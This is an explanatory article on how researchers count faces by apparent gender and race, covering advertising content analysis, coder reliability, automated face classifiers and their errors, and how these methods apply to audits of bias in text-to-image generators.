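# Counting faces by apparent gender and race, from advertising studies to audits of image generators

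## What is counted when researchers count faces in images?

Researchers count faces to measure who appears in a large collection of images. They find the faces, sort them by apparent gender or apparent race, and report each group's share of the total. Apparent gender and race are how an observer or a program classifies a face, which may differ from how the person identifies. Scholars of advertising have counted people this way for about seventy years, at first by eye and more recently with software. Researchers now use the same procedure on text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts, to learn whom a model depicts when the prompt is underspecified. An underspecified prompt names a role, such as "a doctor", but no gender or race.

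Counting faces is a form of content analysis, in which researchers sort media content into categories, then count and compare the results. Bernard Berelson's textbook, quoted in *Content Analysis Introduction*, defined the method as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is what anyone can see. A coder may record that a woman in an advertisement is holding a mop, but does not interpret what the advertiser meant by it.

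Much early content analysis concerned films and propaganda, according to *Milestones in the History of Content Analysis* (Neuendorf, 2002). For the Payne Fund studies, a research programme on cinema and children that began in 1928, Edgar Dale of Ohio State University sorted written descriptions of 1,500 films into ten types. When he tested the scheme on 300 of them, coders agreed 87% of the time on average. He also sent trained coders to watch 115 films in cinemas and accepted only details that more than one coder reported. Harold Lasswell, a political scientist who studied wartime propaganda, developed early forms of pilot testing, coder training and reliability checks. In 1967 George Gerbner's Cultural Indicators Project began its long-running counts of violence on American television.

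### Counting by hand

A hand count starts with a sample. Matthes, Prieler and Adam (2016), in *Gender-Role Portrayals in Television Advertising Across the Globe*, recorded prime-time television in 13 countries over three days in May 2014 and kept 1,755 advertisements after removing duplicates. For gender, their unit of analysis (the item that gets one entry in the data) was the primary character, so an advertisement showing a crowd counted once. Their codebook, the written rules for assigning categories, also covered the voiceover, the product, the setting, and the character's age and working role. The result depended on what was counted. Women made up 50.7% of the primary characters, but only 32% of the advertisements had a female voiceover, while 61.8% had a male one.

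Duerksen, Mikail and colleagues (2005), in *Health disparities and advertising content of women's magazines*, counted a face of any size if at least half of it was visible, and ignored people photographed from behind. They reported both the number of pages with a face and the total number of faces, which can give different results. In the magazines for Black readers, Black faces appeared on 30 pages of advertisements for products the team judged good for health, and on 23 pages of advertisements for products it judged harmful, such as cigarettes and alcohol. But each set of advertisements contained 47 Black faces in total.

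Coders cannot always judge race or ethnicity from an image. Duerksen and colleagues stopped counting Hispanic faces because even the four Hispanic members of the team could not identify them with modest confidence. In *Musculoskeletal Magazine Advertising Focuses on White Individuals and Overlooks Minority Consumers* (2025), Tung, Rankin and colleagues used two reviewers and a third to settle disputes, but still recorded the model's race as unknown in 77 of the 785 advertisements that showed people.

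Because judgments like these vary, at least two people normally code some or all of the same items, and the researcher reports how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people guessing would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for that. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians each class 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal; two coders sorting 20 faces into two groups would use the same arithmetic. The obstetricians agree on 17 traces, a proportion of 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each handed out labels at random at those rates, both would choose "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and both would choose "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the agreement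 beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. The correction for chance matters most when one group is rare, as is usual in advertising. Stevenson (2009), in *Four Decades Of African American Portrayals In Magazine Advertising*, coded 1,542 advertisements with people in them, and an independent observer who rechecked a portion agreed with him about the models' race 91% of the time. But only 194 of the advertisements, about 13%, showed a Black person. Two coders who applied that label at random to 13% of advertisements would agree about 78% of the time. If the coding comes down to whether a Black person is present, 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, which is respectable but much less impressive than 91% sounds. Duerksen and colleagues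 report a kappa of 0.92, but it covers their whole codebook, most of which dealt with products, so it is weak evidence about how reliably they coded race. Reliability has been a problem across the field, and *Content-Analysis Research*, a review of 128 published studies, found that researchers generally needed to improve how they applied the method.

### Why advertising scholars count

*Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media* (An and Kwak, 2019) cites counts of race in print going back to a 1953 analysis of magazine pictures by Shuey, King and Griffith. Later researchers repeated such counts to see what had changed. Humphrey and Schuman (1984) compared two magazines in 1950 and 1980 and found that Black people had stopped appearing as maids and servants. Among advertisements that showed people, Stevenson found at least one Black person in 5.4%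 in 1975 and 21.1% in 2005, when Black Americans were 13.1% of the population.

According to *Images of women in the advertising of six magazines*, Courtney and Lockeretz found in 1970 that 9% of the women in magazine advertisements appeared as workers, while 43.3% of American women were in the labour force. In 1975 McArthur and Resko published a scheme for coding the central characters of television commercials by gender, role, location and several other variables. *Gender representations and portrayal of adults in children's television advertising* reports that so many researchers adopted the scheme that it became the common basis for comparing countries and decades.

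An and Kwak give two theories as the field's usual grounds for thinking it matters who appears in images. Social learning theory, which they credit to the psychologist Albert Bandura, holds that people pick up behaviour and attitudes by observing others, without first-hand experience. Cultivation theory, which comes from Gerbner, holds that images viewers see repeatedly shape their beliefs about the world. On that account, the overall proportions matter much more than any single advertisement, which is a good reason to count faces.

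However, a count cannot confirm either theory, because it only shows what was on the page. Testing whether that changed anyone's mind takes an experiment. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) combines an analysis of 14,184 advertising images that show a person with survey experiments on how advertisements affect participants' biases.

### What the software does

Human coders are slow and cost money. An automated count replaces them with three steps. Face detection finds each face in an image and draws a box around it, without identifying anyone. An attribute classifier then assigns each detected face a label such as "female" or "Asian". Finally, the program adds up the labels to calculate the observed share, which is the proportion of faces that the classifier assigns to a group. The true share is the proportion that careful human labelling of the same images would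 give.

Suppose an advertisement shows two women and two men at a restaurant table, so the true share of women is 50%. If one woman has turned towards the window and the detector misses her, the program counts one woman among three faces, or 33%. If the detector finds everyone but the classifier labels a short-haired woman "male", the program counts one woman among four faces, or 25%. If both steps work but a mirror behind the table shows one of the men a second time, the program counts two women among five faces, or 40%. Errors can also cancel out. If the detector misses one woman and one man, the share is still 50%, even though the program has counted only half the people.

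Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020), in *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, tested detection and labelling separately. They had taken a frame every two seconds from 3,776 films and found close to 10 million faces. For the test, they drew 1,000 frames from different films, in each of which the software had found exactly one face, and asked people at their research centre to check them. In 977 frames, the box drawn by the software contained a face. In 137, the reviewers saw another face that the software had missed, so misses outnumbered false alarms by about six to one. The test was limited because it left out frames in which the software found no face or several.

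Double counting is sometimes deliberate. In their films, sampled at one frame every two seconds, the software found an average of 2,596 faces per film, and a leading actor must account for a large number of those. That count would be a hopeless measure of who got cast, but it is about right for measuring whose faces the audience spends its time looking at. The same choice arises with advertisements that run more than once. Matthes and colleagues dropped the repeats, whereas Stevenson did not try to control for them. Counting repeats can make sense because a repeated advertisement reaches readers repeatedly.

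### Recall and the confusion matrix

Labelling errors need a finer description than a single accuracy figure, because the classifier may do better on one group than on another. A confusion matrix supplies it. For each true group, it gives the proportion of faces that receives each label. Here is an invented example with 100 women and 100 men, all of whom the detector has found:

| True group | Labelled female | Labelled male |
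|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 10% |
| Men | 5% | 95% |

Recall is the proportion of a group's faces that the classifier labels correctly. Here it is 90% for the 100 women and 95% for the 100 men. The classifier labels 95 of the 200 faces female (90 women and 5 men), so the observed share of women is 47.5%, while the true share is 50%. It mislabels 15 faces, but the count of women is off by only five because the 5 men labeled female partly offset the 10 women labeled male.

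Precision, the share of faces given a label that actually belong to that group, is easily confused with recall, the share of a group's faces that get the right label. Mazières and colleagues measured precision. The software had labelled half of their 1,000 test faces female and half male. Leaving out the few cases that were doubtful or had no face, 304 of the 466 faces labelled female belonged to women (65%), and 410 of the 485 labelled male belonged to men (84.5%). The same numbers show that the software recognised 304 of the 379 women in the sample (80%), but that figure holds only for a collection in which the software labels half the faces female, because the researchers drew the sample that way. To measure recall directly, researchers have to start with faces whose group people have already established and then check how the software labels them.

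Recall also leaves out the people the detector missed. If the detector missed more women than men, the observed share would be wrong even if the classifier were perfect on both groups.

### Sampling a generator

A researcher can count every advertisement in a magazine issue, but a text-to-image model has no fixed set of pictures to count, because the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. One request for "a doctor" may produce a young woman in a corridor and the next an old man at a desk. Developers train many of these models by adding noise, or random variation, to captioned pictures and having the model estimate that noise. To make a new picture, a program starts with nothing but noise. At each step, the model uses the prompt to estimate the noise and the program removes some of it, until a picture remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. Other models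 build the picture piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so their results also vary.

A prompt therefore has a distribution of possible outputs, and researchers who want to know the share of women among the doctors a model generates have to sample that distribution, much as pollsters sample voters. A single image is almost no evidence of the share. If women make up 30% of the doctors in the long run, 100 independent images will usually show between 21% and 39%, and 1,000 images between 27% and 33%. More images narrow the range, but the estimate applies only to that prompt, model version and settings, so "a doctor" and "a photo of a doctor at work" have to be sampled separately.

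Face detectors and classifiers run on generated images just as they do on photographs, and the resulting percentage looks like one from a study of advertisements, but it is much less clear that it means the same thing. An advertising scholar counts images that other people made and published, while someone auditing a generator creates the images by choosing the prompts, then relies on software that may be more or less accurate on synthetic faces than on real ones. It is therefore uncertain whether a counting method designed for advertisements can be used to audit a generator at all and, if it can, how far to trust the result.

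## How are faces in advertisements counted, and what have the counts found?

Automated counts of advertising became practical once companies began selling face software that researchers could run on any folder of images. An and Kwak, then at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, used such software in 2019 to measure who appears in the pictures that large American brands post on social media. In an earlier study of journalism, *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016), they ran Microsoft's face software on press photographs and found that the percentage of women differed starkly between sections of a single outlet, CNN. Every choice in the advertising study can change its final percentages, some of which contradict one another.

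### From brands to labelled faces

An and Kwak merged two 2016 rankings of global brands and kept the U.S. consumer brands with an official Instagram or Facebook account. Many of these brands run separate regional accounts (Starbucks has one for the Middle East), so An and Kwak used only each brand's main account. They downloaded every image it had posted up to November 2017, then dropped any brand with 50 or fewer images containing faces, which left 73 brands and 85,957 images. They counted anything an official account posted as an advertisement, so a casual staff snapshot would have had the same weight as a professionally cast campaign.

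An and Kwak then ran Face++, a commercial service that detects faces and labels each one by gender (male or female) and race (White, Black or Asian). An earlier test had found it more than 90% accurate on both. Face++ also gives its labels a confidence score, and An and Kwak discarded images that scored below 0.7. This cut-off removes doubtful labels, but it can also bias the result. If scores tend to be lower for Black women than for White men, it removes a larger share of the images of Black women, and their observed share falls even if every remaining label is right. An and Kwak give no breakdown of the images they discarded.

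Face++ has only three races to choose from, while the 2010 US census has more. White, Black and Asian Americans made up 72%, 13% and 5% of the population, which adds up to 90%. To compare like with like, An and Kwak rescaled the three figures so that they add up to 100%:

| Apparent race | Instagram | Facebook | Rescaled 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.2% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Black | 8.9% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
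| Asian | 16.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% |

White models appear nearly in proportion to their share of the US population. Black models appear at about 60% of the census rate on Instagram and 50% on Facebook, and Black women make up only 2.9% of all models on Instagram and 3.6% on Facebook. Asian models appear at two to three times the census rate. An and Kwak suspect that the brands are trying to attract customers in Asia, which is plausible for companies that sell worldwide but also makes the US census a questionable baseline for these accounts.

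The table is harder to interpret because Face++ had no Latino label and classified every Latino face as White, Black or Asian. The census records Hispanic origin separately from race, so its race categories also include Latinos, but Face++ may not divide them in the same proportions. If it labels many Latino faces Asian, part of the Asian surplus is an artefact.

The table also counts appearances rather than people, so a brand that hires one Black athlete and posts her picture 40 times gets the same result as one that hires 40 Black models and posts each once.

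### Two ratios, and a contradiction

To compare brands, An and Kwak calculated two ratios for each one:

gender diversity = women / (women + men)

racial diversity = (Asian + Black) / (Asian + Black + White)

The names are misleading because the ratios are just the share of women and the share of people who are not White. Victoria's Secret, where more than 90% of the models are women, gets a gender diversity above 0.9, while a brand with equal numbers of women and men gets 0.5. An and Kwak considered entropy, which is highest when all groups are the same size, but preferred a ratio that is easy to interpret and had been used in earlier studies of race.

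Racial diversity varies widely between brands, from 0.05 for Expedia on Instagram to 0.49 for Nike on Facebook. Cosmetics, retail and insurance brands show the most women, and car, drinks and transport brands show the fewest, but An and Kwak had too few brands in each sector to test the difference.

Averaged over brands, gender diversity is close to parity, at 0.505 on Instagram and 0.471 on Facebook. Average racial diversity is higher on Facebook (0.281) than on Instagram (0.219). This conflicts with the shares in the table, which indicate more racial diversity on Instagram, where 25.7% of the models are Asian or Black, against 20.7% on Facebook.

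In principle both could be true, since a pooled count gives more weight to brands that post a lot. But An and Kwak also report mean shares for White women and White men, which add up to 0.74 on Instagram and 0.79 on Facebook. That matches the table and leaves about 0.26 and 0.21 for everyone else. It seems likely that the platform names on the two diversity averages were swapped, since switching them would remove most of the conflict, although the paper's discussion also describes Facebook as more diverse. Either way, the share of Black models on both platforms is well below the census figure.

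### Who appears with whom

An and Kwak also examined which people advertisers show together. They took the images with at least one woman and one man, which in advertising often means a couple or a family, and counted every pairing of a woman with a man. For example, a picture of an Asian woman, an Asian man and a Black man contains two such pairs. With three race categories, there are nine possible kinds of pair. The most common was a White woman with a White man, at 60.3% of pairs on Instagram and 68.9% on Facebook.

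Random pairing would also produce many pairs of White models, so this is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. If 74.2% of models are White and advertisers paired them at random, both models would be White in about 55% of pairs (0.742 × 0.742). The same calculation for Facebook gives 63%.

An and Kwak estimated chance more carefully, by shuffling. Their program kept the number of women and men in every image but moved the models at random from one image to another, so that a White woman from a beach photograph might end up in a kitchen with an Asian man. Then it counted the pairs again. They repeated this 1,000 times and turned the real count into a Z-score:

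Z = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A pair scores 0 if it appears exactly as often as expected by chance, and 2 if it appears two standard deviations more often than that. On both platforms, An and Kwak found positive median scores across brands for all three same-race pairs, and negative scores for pairs of a White model with a model of another race.

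They read this as a sign of implicit opposition to interracial relationships, and point out that only 7% of married couples in the 2010 census were interracial. But the pattern could have a more mundane explanation. Shuffling pairs people from different campaigns, so if a brand shot one set of pictures in Tokyo and another in Ohio, same-race pairs would be more common than expected by chance even if nobody had avoided showing a mixed couple. A Z-score also tends to grow with the number of images, so it is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. The rough calculations above suggest a surplus of White couples of only five or six percentage points.

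The evidence is weaker for another of their conclusions, that White models appear in mixed-gender pictures more readily than Asian and Black models do. The difference between appearing alone and appearing with the other gender was mostly statistically significant for White models but not for the other groups. However, many brands show few Asian or Black models, so their proportions are noisy and a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. In Citi's Facebook images, for example, 74.3% of Asian women appear with a man, but that is only 26 of about 35 appearances.

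### Smiles

Face++ also scores each smile from 0 to 100. Women averaged 55.6 and men 42.8, a difference of 12.8 points. An and Kwak call this effect large, citing a Cohen's d of 1.047. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points here.

Individual faces can't vary that little, because many score near 0 and many near 100. If half the faces scored 0 and half 100, the standard deviation would be 50. The effect size must therefore describe averages for whole brands. Brands tend to show women smiling more than men, but in a random pair of one woman and one man from these pictures, the man would quite often have the bigger smile. Unlike women in general, Asian women appear without a smile more often than with a full one.

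### Counting seconds of video

In a video, a face may stay on screen for a second or a minute, and someone may speak without appearing. To account for this, the Geena Davis Institute, which the actor founded in 2004 to study gender in media, worked with engineers at the University of Southern California on a tool that measures women's screen time and speaking time. Google's philanthropic arm provided money for the project.

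According to the Geena Davis Institute's *Bias and Inclusion in Advertising* (2019), the tool detects faces, ignoring detections with a confidence below 0.25, and joins the boxes around one face in successive frames into a "face track". For each track, it averages the estimated probability that the face is female and labels the whole track female if the average is above 0.5. It then adds up the faces in all the tracks and calculates the women's share.

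Averaging helps when mistakes are brief. Suppose a woman is on screen for 100 frames, and the software gives a probability of 0.8 that she is female in 80 of them but only 0.3 in the 20 where she turns her head. A frame-by-frame count would record those 20 frames as male. Her average is 0.7, so the tool records all 100 as female. But if the software misreads her throughout, with an average of 0.45, the tool records all 100 as male. In the institute's check, the two ways of counting gave similar results.

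For speech, the tool removes music, sound effects and silence, splits the rest into single-speaker segments, and classifies each voice as male or female.

The institute describes its screen-time figure as the percentage of an advertisement's duration that women are on screen, but the formula gives their share of detected faces. If a woman and a man stand side by side for a whole advertisement, each is on screen for 100% of it, but the formula gives the woman 50%.

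The Geena Davis Institute (2017) applied the tool to more than 2,000 English-language advertising films entered in Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's awards festival. It reported that men got about four times as much screen time as women and spoke about seven times as much. A quarter of the advertisements featured only men, and 5% featured only women.

Women had 20.1% of screen time and 12.5% of speaking time in advertisements from 2006 to 2017, but 38% and 39.2% in those from 2018. Their share of characters rose much less, from 34.9% to 39.9%. The institute calls this a significant improvement, but the 2018 sample had only 133 advertisements, from 23 countries, whereas the earlier ones came from five. According to *Study: Progress For Women, People Of Color In Ads Has Stalled*, in the trade outlet MediaPost, men again had twice the screen time and speaking time of women a year later.

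The long-term trend is more credible than any single year's figure. In a later report, the Geena Davis Institute found that women's share of prominent characters rose from 33.9% in 2006 to 43.7% in 2023. The institute's *Twenty years of diverse representation in advertising* extends the series to 2025.

### Ordinary advertisements and their sectors

Award entries are a small and unusual part of advertising. Davis, in *What 2.7M YouTube ads reveal about gender bias in marketing*, describes a much broader count by her institute and Google. It covered 2.7 million videos that advertisers uploaded between January 2015 and March 2019, with more than 550 billion views. Women had 44% of the screen time and 40% of the speaking time. Google had trained the software on people who stated their own gender, but the software could still only judge a new face by its appearance.

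The total combines sectors that differ widely. Women had 28% of the screen time in car advertisements and 58% in retail. A collection with more car advertisements and fewer retail ones would therefore show a smaller share of women, even if no advertiser changed anything. The mix of sectors also complicates Davis's finding that videos with at least as many women as men drew 30% more views, which she takes as evidence of demand for inclusive content. Some sectors may be more popular than others, and advertisers also pay for many of the views.

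In Britain, *Ads still cast more men than women despite diversity push* (Farey-Jones, 2023) reports on a count by Extreme Reach, a company that delivers advertising files, of more than 100,000 video advertisements. Men stayed at about 60% of the people on screen from 2019 to 2022, while their share of voices rose from 60% to 64%. These are a vendor's figures, and the article gives no error rate for the software.

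The copywriter Dave Trott told Farey-Jones that the imbalance comes from habit. When a script said only "presenter", the role used to go to a White man of about 40, and in his view "it's just what happens when you don't specify anything else". Similarly, when a prompt doesn't specify details such as a person's gender or race, the image generator fills them in.

| Count | Material | Women's share | What it is a share of |
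|---|---|---|---|
| An and Kwak | Brand posts on Instagram and Facebook | 50.5% and 47.1% | Faces, averaged over brands |
| Geena Davis Institute | Cannes Lions, 2006–2017 | 20.1% | Screen time |
| Geena Davis Institute | Cannes Lions, 2018 | 38% | Screen time |
| Davis | YouTube advertisements, 2015–2019 | 44% | Screen time |
| Farey-Jones | UK video advertisements, 2019–2022 | About 40% | People on screen |

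Men outnumber women in all the video counts, but the margin varies too much for one percentage to represent advertising as a whole.

### What people still coded by hand

Software measured only gender in the institute's 2018 sample. Seven researchers, after 29 hours of training and preparation, hand-coded the race, sexual orientation and disability of 1,115 characters, as well as their activities, locations and jobs. They found that 25.6% of the men had an occupation, compared with 13.8% of the women.

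For a companion to the YouTube study, 13 researchers coded 4,171 characters in 978 of the most-watched advertisements. According to Google's marketing site Think with Google, they judged race from skin colour, facial features and context, such as the race of a character's family. They judged sexuality from signs of attraction, and disability from cues such as a diagnosis or hearing voices. A classifier that sees only a cropped face can't use much of this information, such as the race of a character's family or a kiss between two characters.

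The human coders recorded characters as heterosexual unless something suggested otherwise, so their finding that about 2% of advertisements had an LGBTQ+ character is probably too low.

Hand coding can also identify Latino characters, whom An and Kwak could not count separately with Face++'s three race labels. In advertisements with a mostly American audience, only 6% of characters were Latino, compared with over 18% of the US population.

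Extreme Reach tracked ethnicity but withheld the results because categories differ so much between countries. For American television, Google and the institute measured skin tone instead of race. *Using AI to study 12 years of representation in TV* (Singh, 2022) describes how software processed 440 hours of popular scripted shows in under a day and analysed over 12 million face appearances. The gap in screen time between characters with light and dark skin narrowed from 81% in 2010 to 55% in 2021. Skin tone is easier to see than race, but Singh acknowledges that the two are not equivalent.

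### Job advertisements

Some counts need a person to decide which faces to include. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) examined advertisements for truck drivers and nurses that were running in January 2023. The annotators labelled only the people who represented the job, leaving out patients and drivers' families. Of the 159 advertisers that showed truck drivers, 57% showed only men, and of the 259 that showed nurses, 42% showed only women.

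The study calls this discrimination, but an advertiser who uses few pictures can easily show only men by chance. In the United States, 91.9% of truck drivers are men, so an employer who photographed five drivers at random would get five men about 66% of the time. Consistent with this, 76% of advertisers whose only image included a person showed only men, compared with 14% of those with at least 15 images. Among the advertisers who used many pictures, 83% of the driver images with people showed men, and 71% of the nurse images with people showed women. Both jobs were less lopsided in the images than in the actual workforce.

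The pictures may still do harm, whatever the advertiser intended. The study cites an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues in which Facebook chose the audience for two versions of a lumber-industry job advertisement. The audience was 55% Black for the version with a Black man and 28% Black for the version with a White man.

### Magazines, posters and old newspapers

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, by AlDahoul and colleagues, draws on more than 300,000 images, most of them from *Vogue* or film posters. The 14,184 advertisements are a separate check. For *Vogue*, the team also measured how much of the page each model fills, which a count of faces leaves out. White models took up 0.26 megapixels on average and Asian models 0.18. There were 34,590 White models and 881 Asian models.

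White people appeared in 73.9% of the advertisements. The team also classified facial expressions and found anger, fear or disgust on 26% of Middle Eastern models, 16% of Black models and 12% of White models. Those differences are weak evidence about casting because, as the team notes, software for reading emotions can be racially biased.

Two other studies avoid some of the difficulties with race labels, but their methods lose information. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025) merged everyone who wasn't White into one group, because some racial groups had too few plus-sized models to analyse. *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), which covers Hollywood from 1900 to 2024, inferred race and gender from names. Names can show who was in the cast, but not how long each person was on screen.

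Older pictures are also difficult to analyze because developers trained most face software on modern photographs. Wevers and Smits (2020), in *Detecting Faces, Visual Medium Types, and Gender in Historical Advertisements, 1950-1995*, adapted existing programs and detected faces and gender with high accuracy, but gender remained difficult to detect when a face was blurry, very small or very large. If the software misses more women than men in poor prints, improvements in printing over time will raise the observed share of women even if advertisers change nothing.

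Long series can show changes that a single year can't. *What's in a Face?* (2020) found that the share of female faces in *Time* magazine peaked in the 1940s, dipped in the 1950s, peaked again in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s before rising steadily from the early 1990s. Comparing only the 1950s and the 1970s would show only an increase. *Advertising Gender*, by Wevers and Smits, extends this approach beyond head counts to the relative size, position and gaze of men and women in Dutch newspaper advertisements from 1920 to 1990. *The Economist Historical Advertisements* (2021) provides a collection of detected faces going back to 1843.

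### Do the pictures change what viewers believe?

AlDahoul and colleagues tested this with two experiments on advertisements, using about 200 Americans in each group. In one experiment, people guessed what percentage of bank employees are men. Those who had seen no advertisements guessed 65.9% on average. After eight bank advertisements with equal numbers of men and women, the average was 61.1%. After eight with only men, it was 68.8%, but the difference from the first group was not statistically significant.

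The other experiment used advertisements for luxury watches. People guessed what share of households of each race earn more than $500,000 a year. Oddly, all-White advertisements lowered the guesses for every race, including White households, while racially mixed ones made no significant difference. If all-White advertising made people think of wealth as White, the gap between the guesses for White and Black households should have widened, but it was 11.8 points among people who saw no advertisements and 9.8 points after either set. Of the two, only the bank experiment supports the idea that the mix of people in advertisements affects beliefs, at least for a few minutes.

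### Advertisements made by image generators

In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) used the open-source package DeepFace to count faces in both real and generated advertisements. The real ones came from a collection of web advertisements whose messages people had summed up in the form "I should [action] because [reason]". Aghazadeh and Kovashka gave these sentences to three text-to-image models, Flux, DALL-E 3 and AuraFlow. The sentences leave much of the image unspecified. In a further test, the language model Llama 3 first expanded each sentence into a detailed description for AuraFlow.

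| Advertisements | Men | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 64% | 73% | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Flux | 59% | 56% | 10% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 75% | 60% | 2% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| AuraFlow | 84% | 70% | 8% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| AuraFlow with Llama 3 | 62% | 43% | 18% | 26% | 8% | 3% |

Every generator showed a smaller share of White people than the real advertisements did. The share of Black people didn't always rise, and with DALL-E 3 it fell from 13% to 2%. Two of the three models also increased the surplus of men when prompted with the short sentences.

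The figures for single topics are much less reliable. For DALL-E 3's human rights advertisements, the reported share of men is 0%, but so is the share of each of the five races, so the software probably found no faces in them.

The row for real advertisements is also hard to reconcile with the results of AlDahoul and colleagues, who took 14,184 advertisements from the same collection. Their software found a similar share of White people, but it found White women more often than any other group, in 49.6% of the advertisements, even though 64% of the people in the collection are men. The two teams selected their images differently, and one counted advertisements while the other counted people. Different errors in the two programs could also explain part of the gap.

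Aghazadeh and Kovashka then asked AI models to choose the more persuasive of two advertisements that differed only in the race of the person shown. When GPT-4o compared the images, White versions accounted for 27% of the wins, compared with the 17% expected from an even split among six groups. When it read only descriptions of the images, White versions won least often. An advertiser who generated a racially balanced set of pictures and let a model pick the best could therefore end up with an unbalanced campaign.

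The two AuraFlow rows use the same image model and the same messages, but for one of them Llama 3 wrote a longer prompt. This lowered the share of men from 84% to 62% and the share of White people from 70% to 43%. Counts of faces in AuraFlow's advertisements therefore depend on what the prompt writer adds as well as on the image model.

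## What has to change when the images come from a generator?

An audit of a generator differs from a study of advertisements, such as the one by An and Kwak, in four main ways:

| | Advertising archive | Generator audit |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Finite, already published | Unlimited, made for the test |
| Unit compared | Brand | Prompt, or all prompts about one role |
| Weight of each unit in the total | How often the brand posted | How many images the auditor requested |
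| Audience | People who saw the brand's posts | Usually only the auditor |

If 90% of the images for "an engineer" show men, the auditor knows how the model responds to that prompt, but not how many pictures of male engineers people see. That depends on how often they ask for engineers and what else they type. Estimating it would take a sample of real prompts, which usually only the company running the product has.

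The mix of prompts also affects the overall percentage, as the mix of sectors does for advertisements. If a model draws men 90% of the time for one set of jobs and 40% of the time for another, a prompt list with equal numbers of each gives 65% men overall, and a list with three times as many of the first kind gives 77.5%.

### Choosing the prompts

Most audits prompt for occupations, partly because the results can be compared with employment statistics. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, chose 20 jobs, half of them historically male and half historically female. They put each job into five prompt templates, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and made 20 images per template with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models. That comes to 8,000 images, or 100 per job from each model.

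People also ask for pictures of things other than jobs. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, many about everyday activities, objects and places, and made 200 images for each prompt with five models.

A prompt has to leave open only the attribute that the auditor wants to count. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, use "a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom", which works for counting race but not gender, because the prompt already states gender. It can be hard to tell whether a prompt is neutral. When they showed their neutral prompts one at a time to four language models, the models classified between 74% and 89% of them as neutral.

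How the auditor picks the prompts matters too. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 in which one image model, Qwen-Image, leaned towards a stereotype. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the share of stereotyped images will be much higher than in ordinary use. When they made new images for 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones, 61.2% of the kept group leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected group.

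In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for natural-sounding prompts that skew the images as much as possible. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A harmless-looking phrase can therefore greatly change who appears in the images, but a search for extreme cases can't show how often that happens.

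### How much does the wording matter?

Even plain synonyms in a prompt can give different results. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), one model drew men more than 90% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". Another model's results hardly changed with the wording.

Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the share of men across their five templates. It averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the model. Much of that could be noise, because with 20 images per template, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share is 50%, and about 5 points when it is 95%. An average of 13.3 points is more than chance would be expected to produce at any share, so at least the model with that average does seem to respond to the wording.

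In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They recorded many visual details, including gender, clothing and tools, for 92 occupations and tested whether each detail stayed equally common when the wording changed. They found no significant difference for 93.3% of the combinations of job and detail. But the average detail appeared in only about 1% of the images, and a test on something that rare will usually miss a real change, so the result is weak evidence that gender shares are stable.

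An audit has to try different wordings of a prompt, not just make more images from one. *MineTheGap* (2025) compared 15 images made from a single prompt with 15 made from rewordings of it, and the reworded set was often visibly more varied. A program had picked the prompts for their bias, so the difference is probably smaller for a typical prompt.

### Portraits, scenes and groups

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, added the same instruction to every prompt, requesting a "photorealistic portrait of exactly one person looking directly at the camera", with a neutral expression and a clean background, in the style of a standard ID photo. This was meant to make race and skin tone easier to classify. Requesting only one person also avoids images where it is unclear which face is the doctor's and which is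 the patient's.

An audit that asks for ID photos tests a use that few people have for an image generator. A marketer is more likely to ask for a nurse comforting a patient, and the ID portraits may be a poor guide to who would appear in that picture. The words "ID photo" could also change whom the model draws. ID photos also rule out most of what An and Kwak measured beyond head counts, since the people in them don't smile or stand next to anyone.

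Kolli and colleagues found some evidence that the setting matters less than feared. They compared a plain prompt ("a photo of a nurse") with prompts that put the person in a related or an unrelated place, and nurses were shown as women in about 99% of the images for all three kinds of prompt. However, a share that starts at 99% has little room to change, so the test is more informative for jobs with a more even gender split. The sensible compromise is to run the same jobs with and without a setting and check whether the shares agree.

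When a prompt asks for several people, the faces in the resulting image are not independent draws, because the model composes them together. An auditor should therefore treat the image as the unit when calculating a margin of error, even if the audit counts faces. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) tests individuals and groups separately, with group prompts such as "generate an image of three construction workers".

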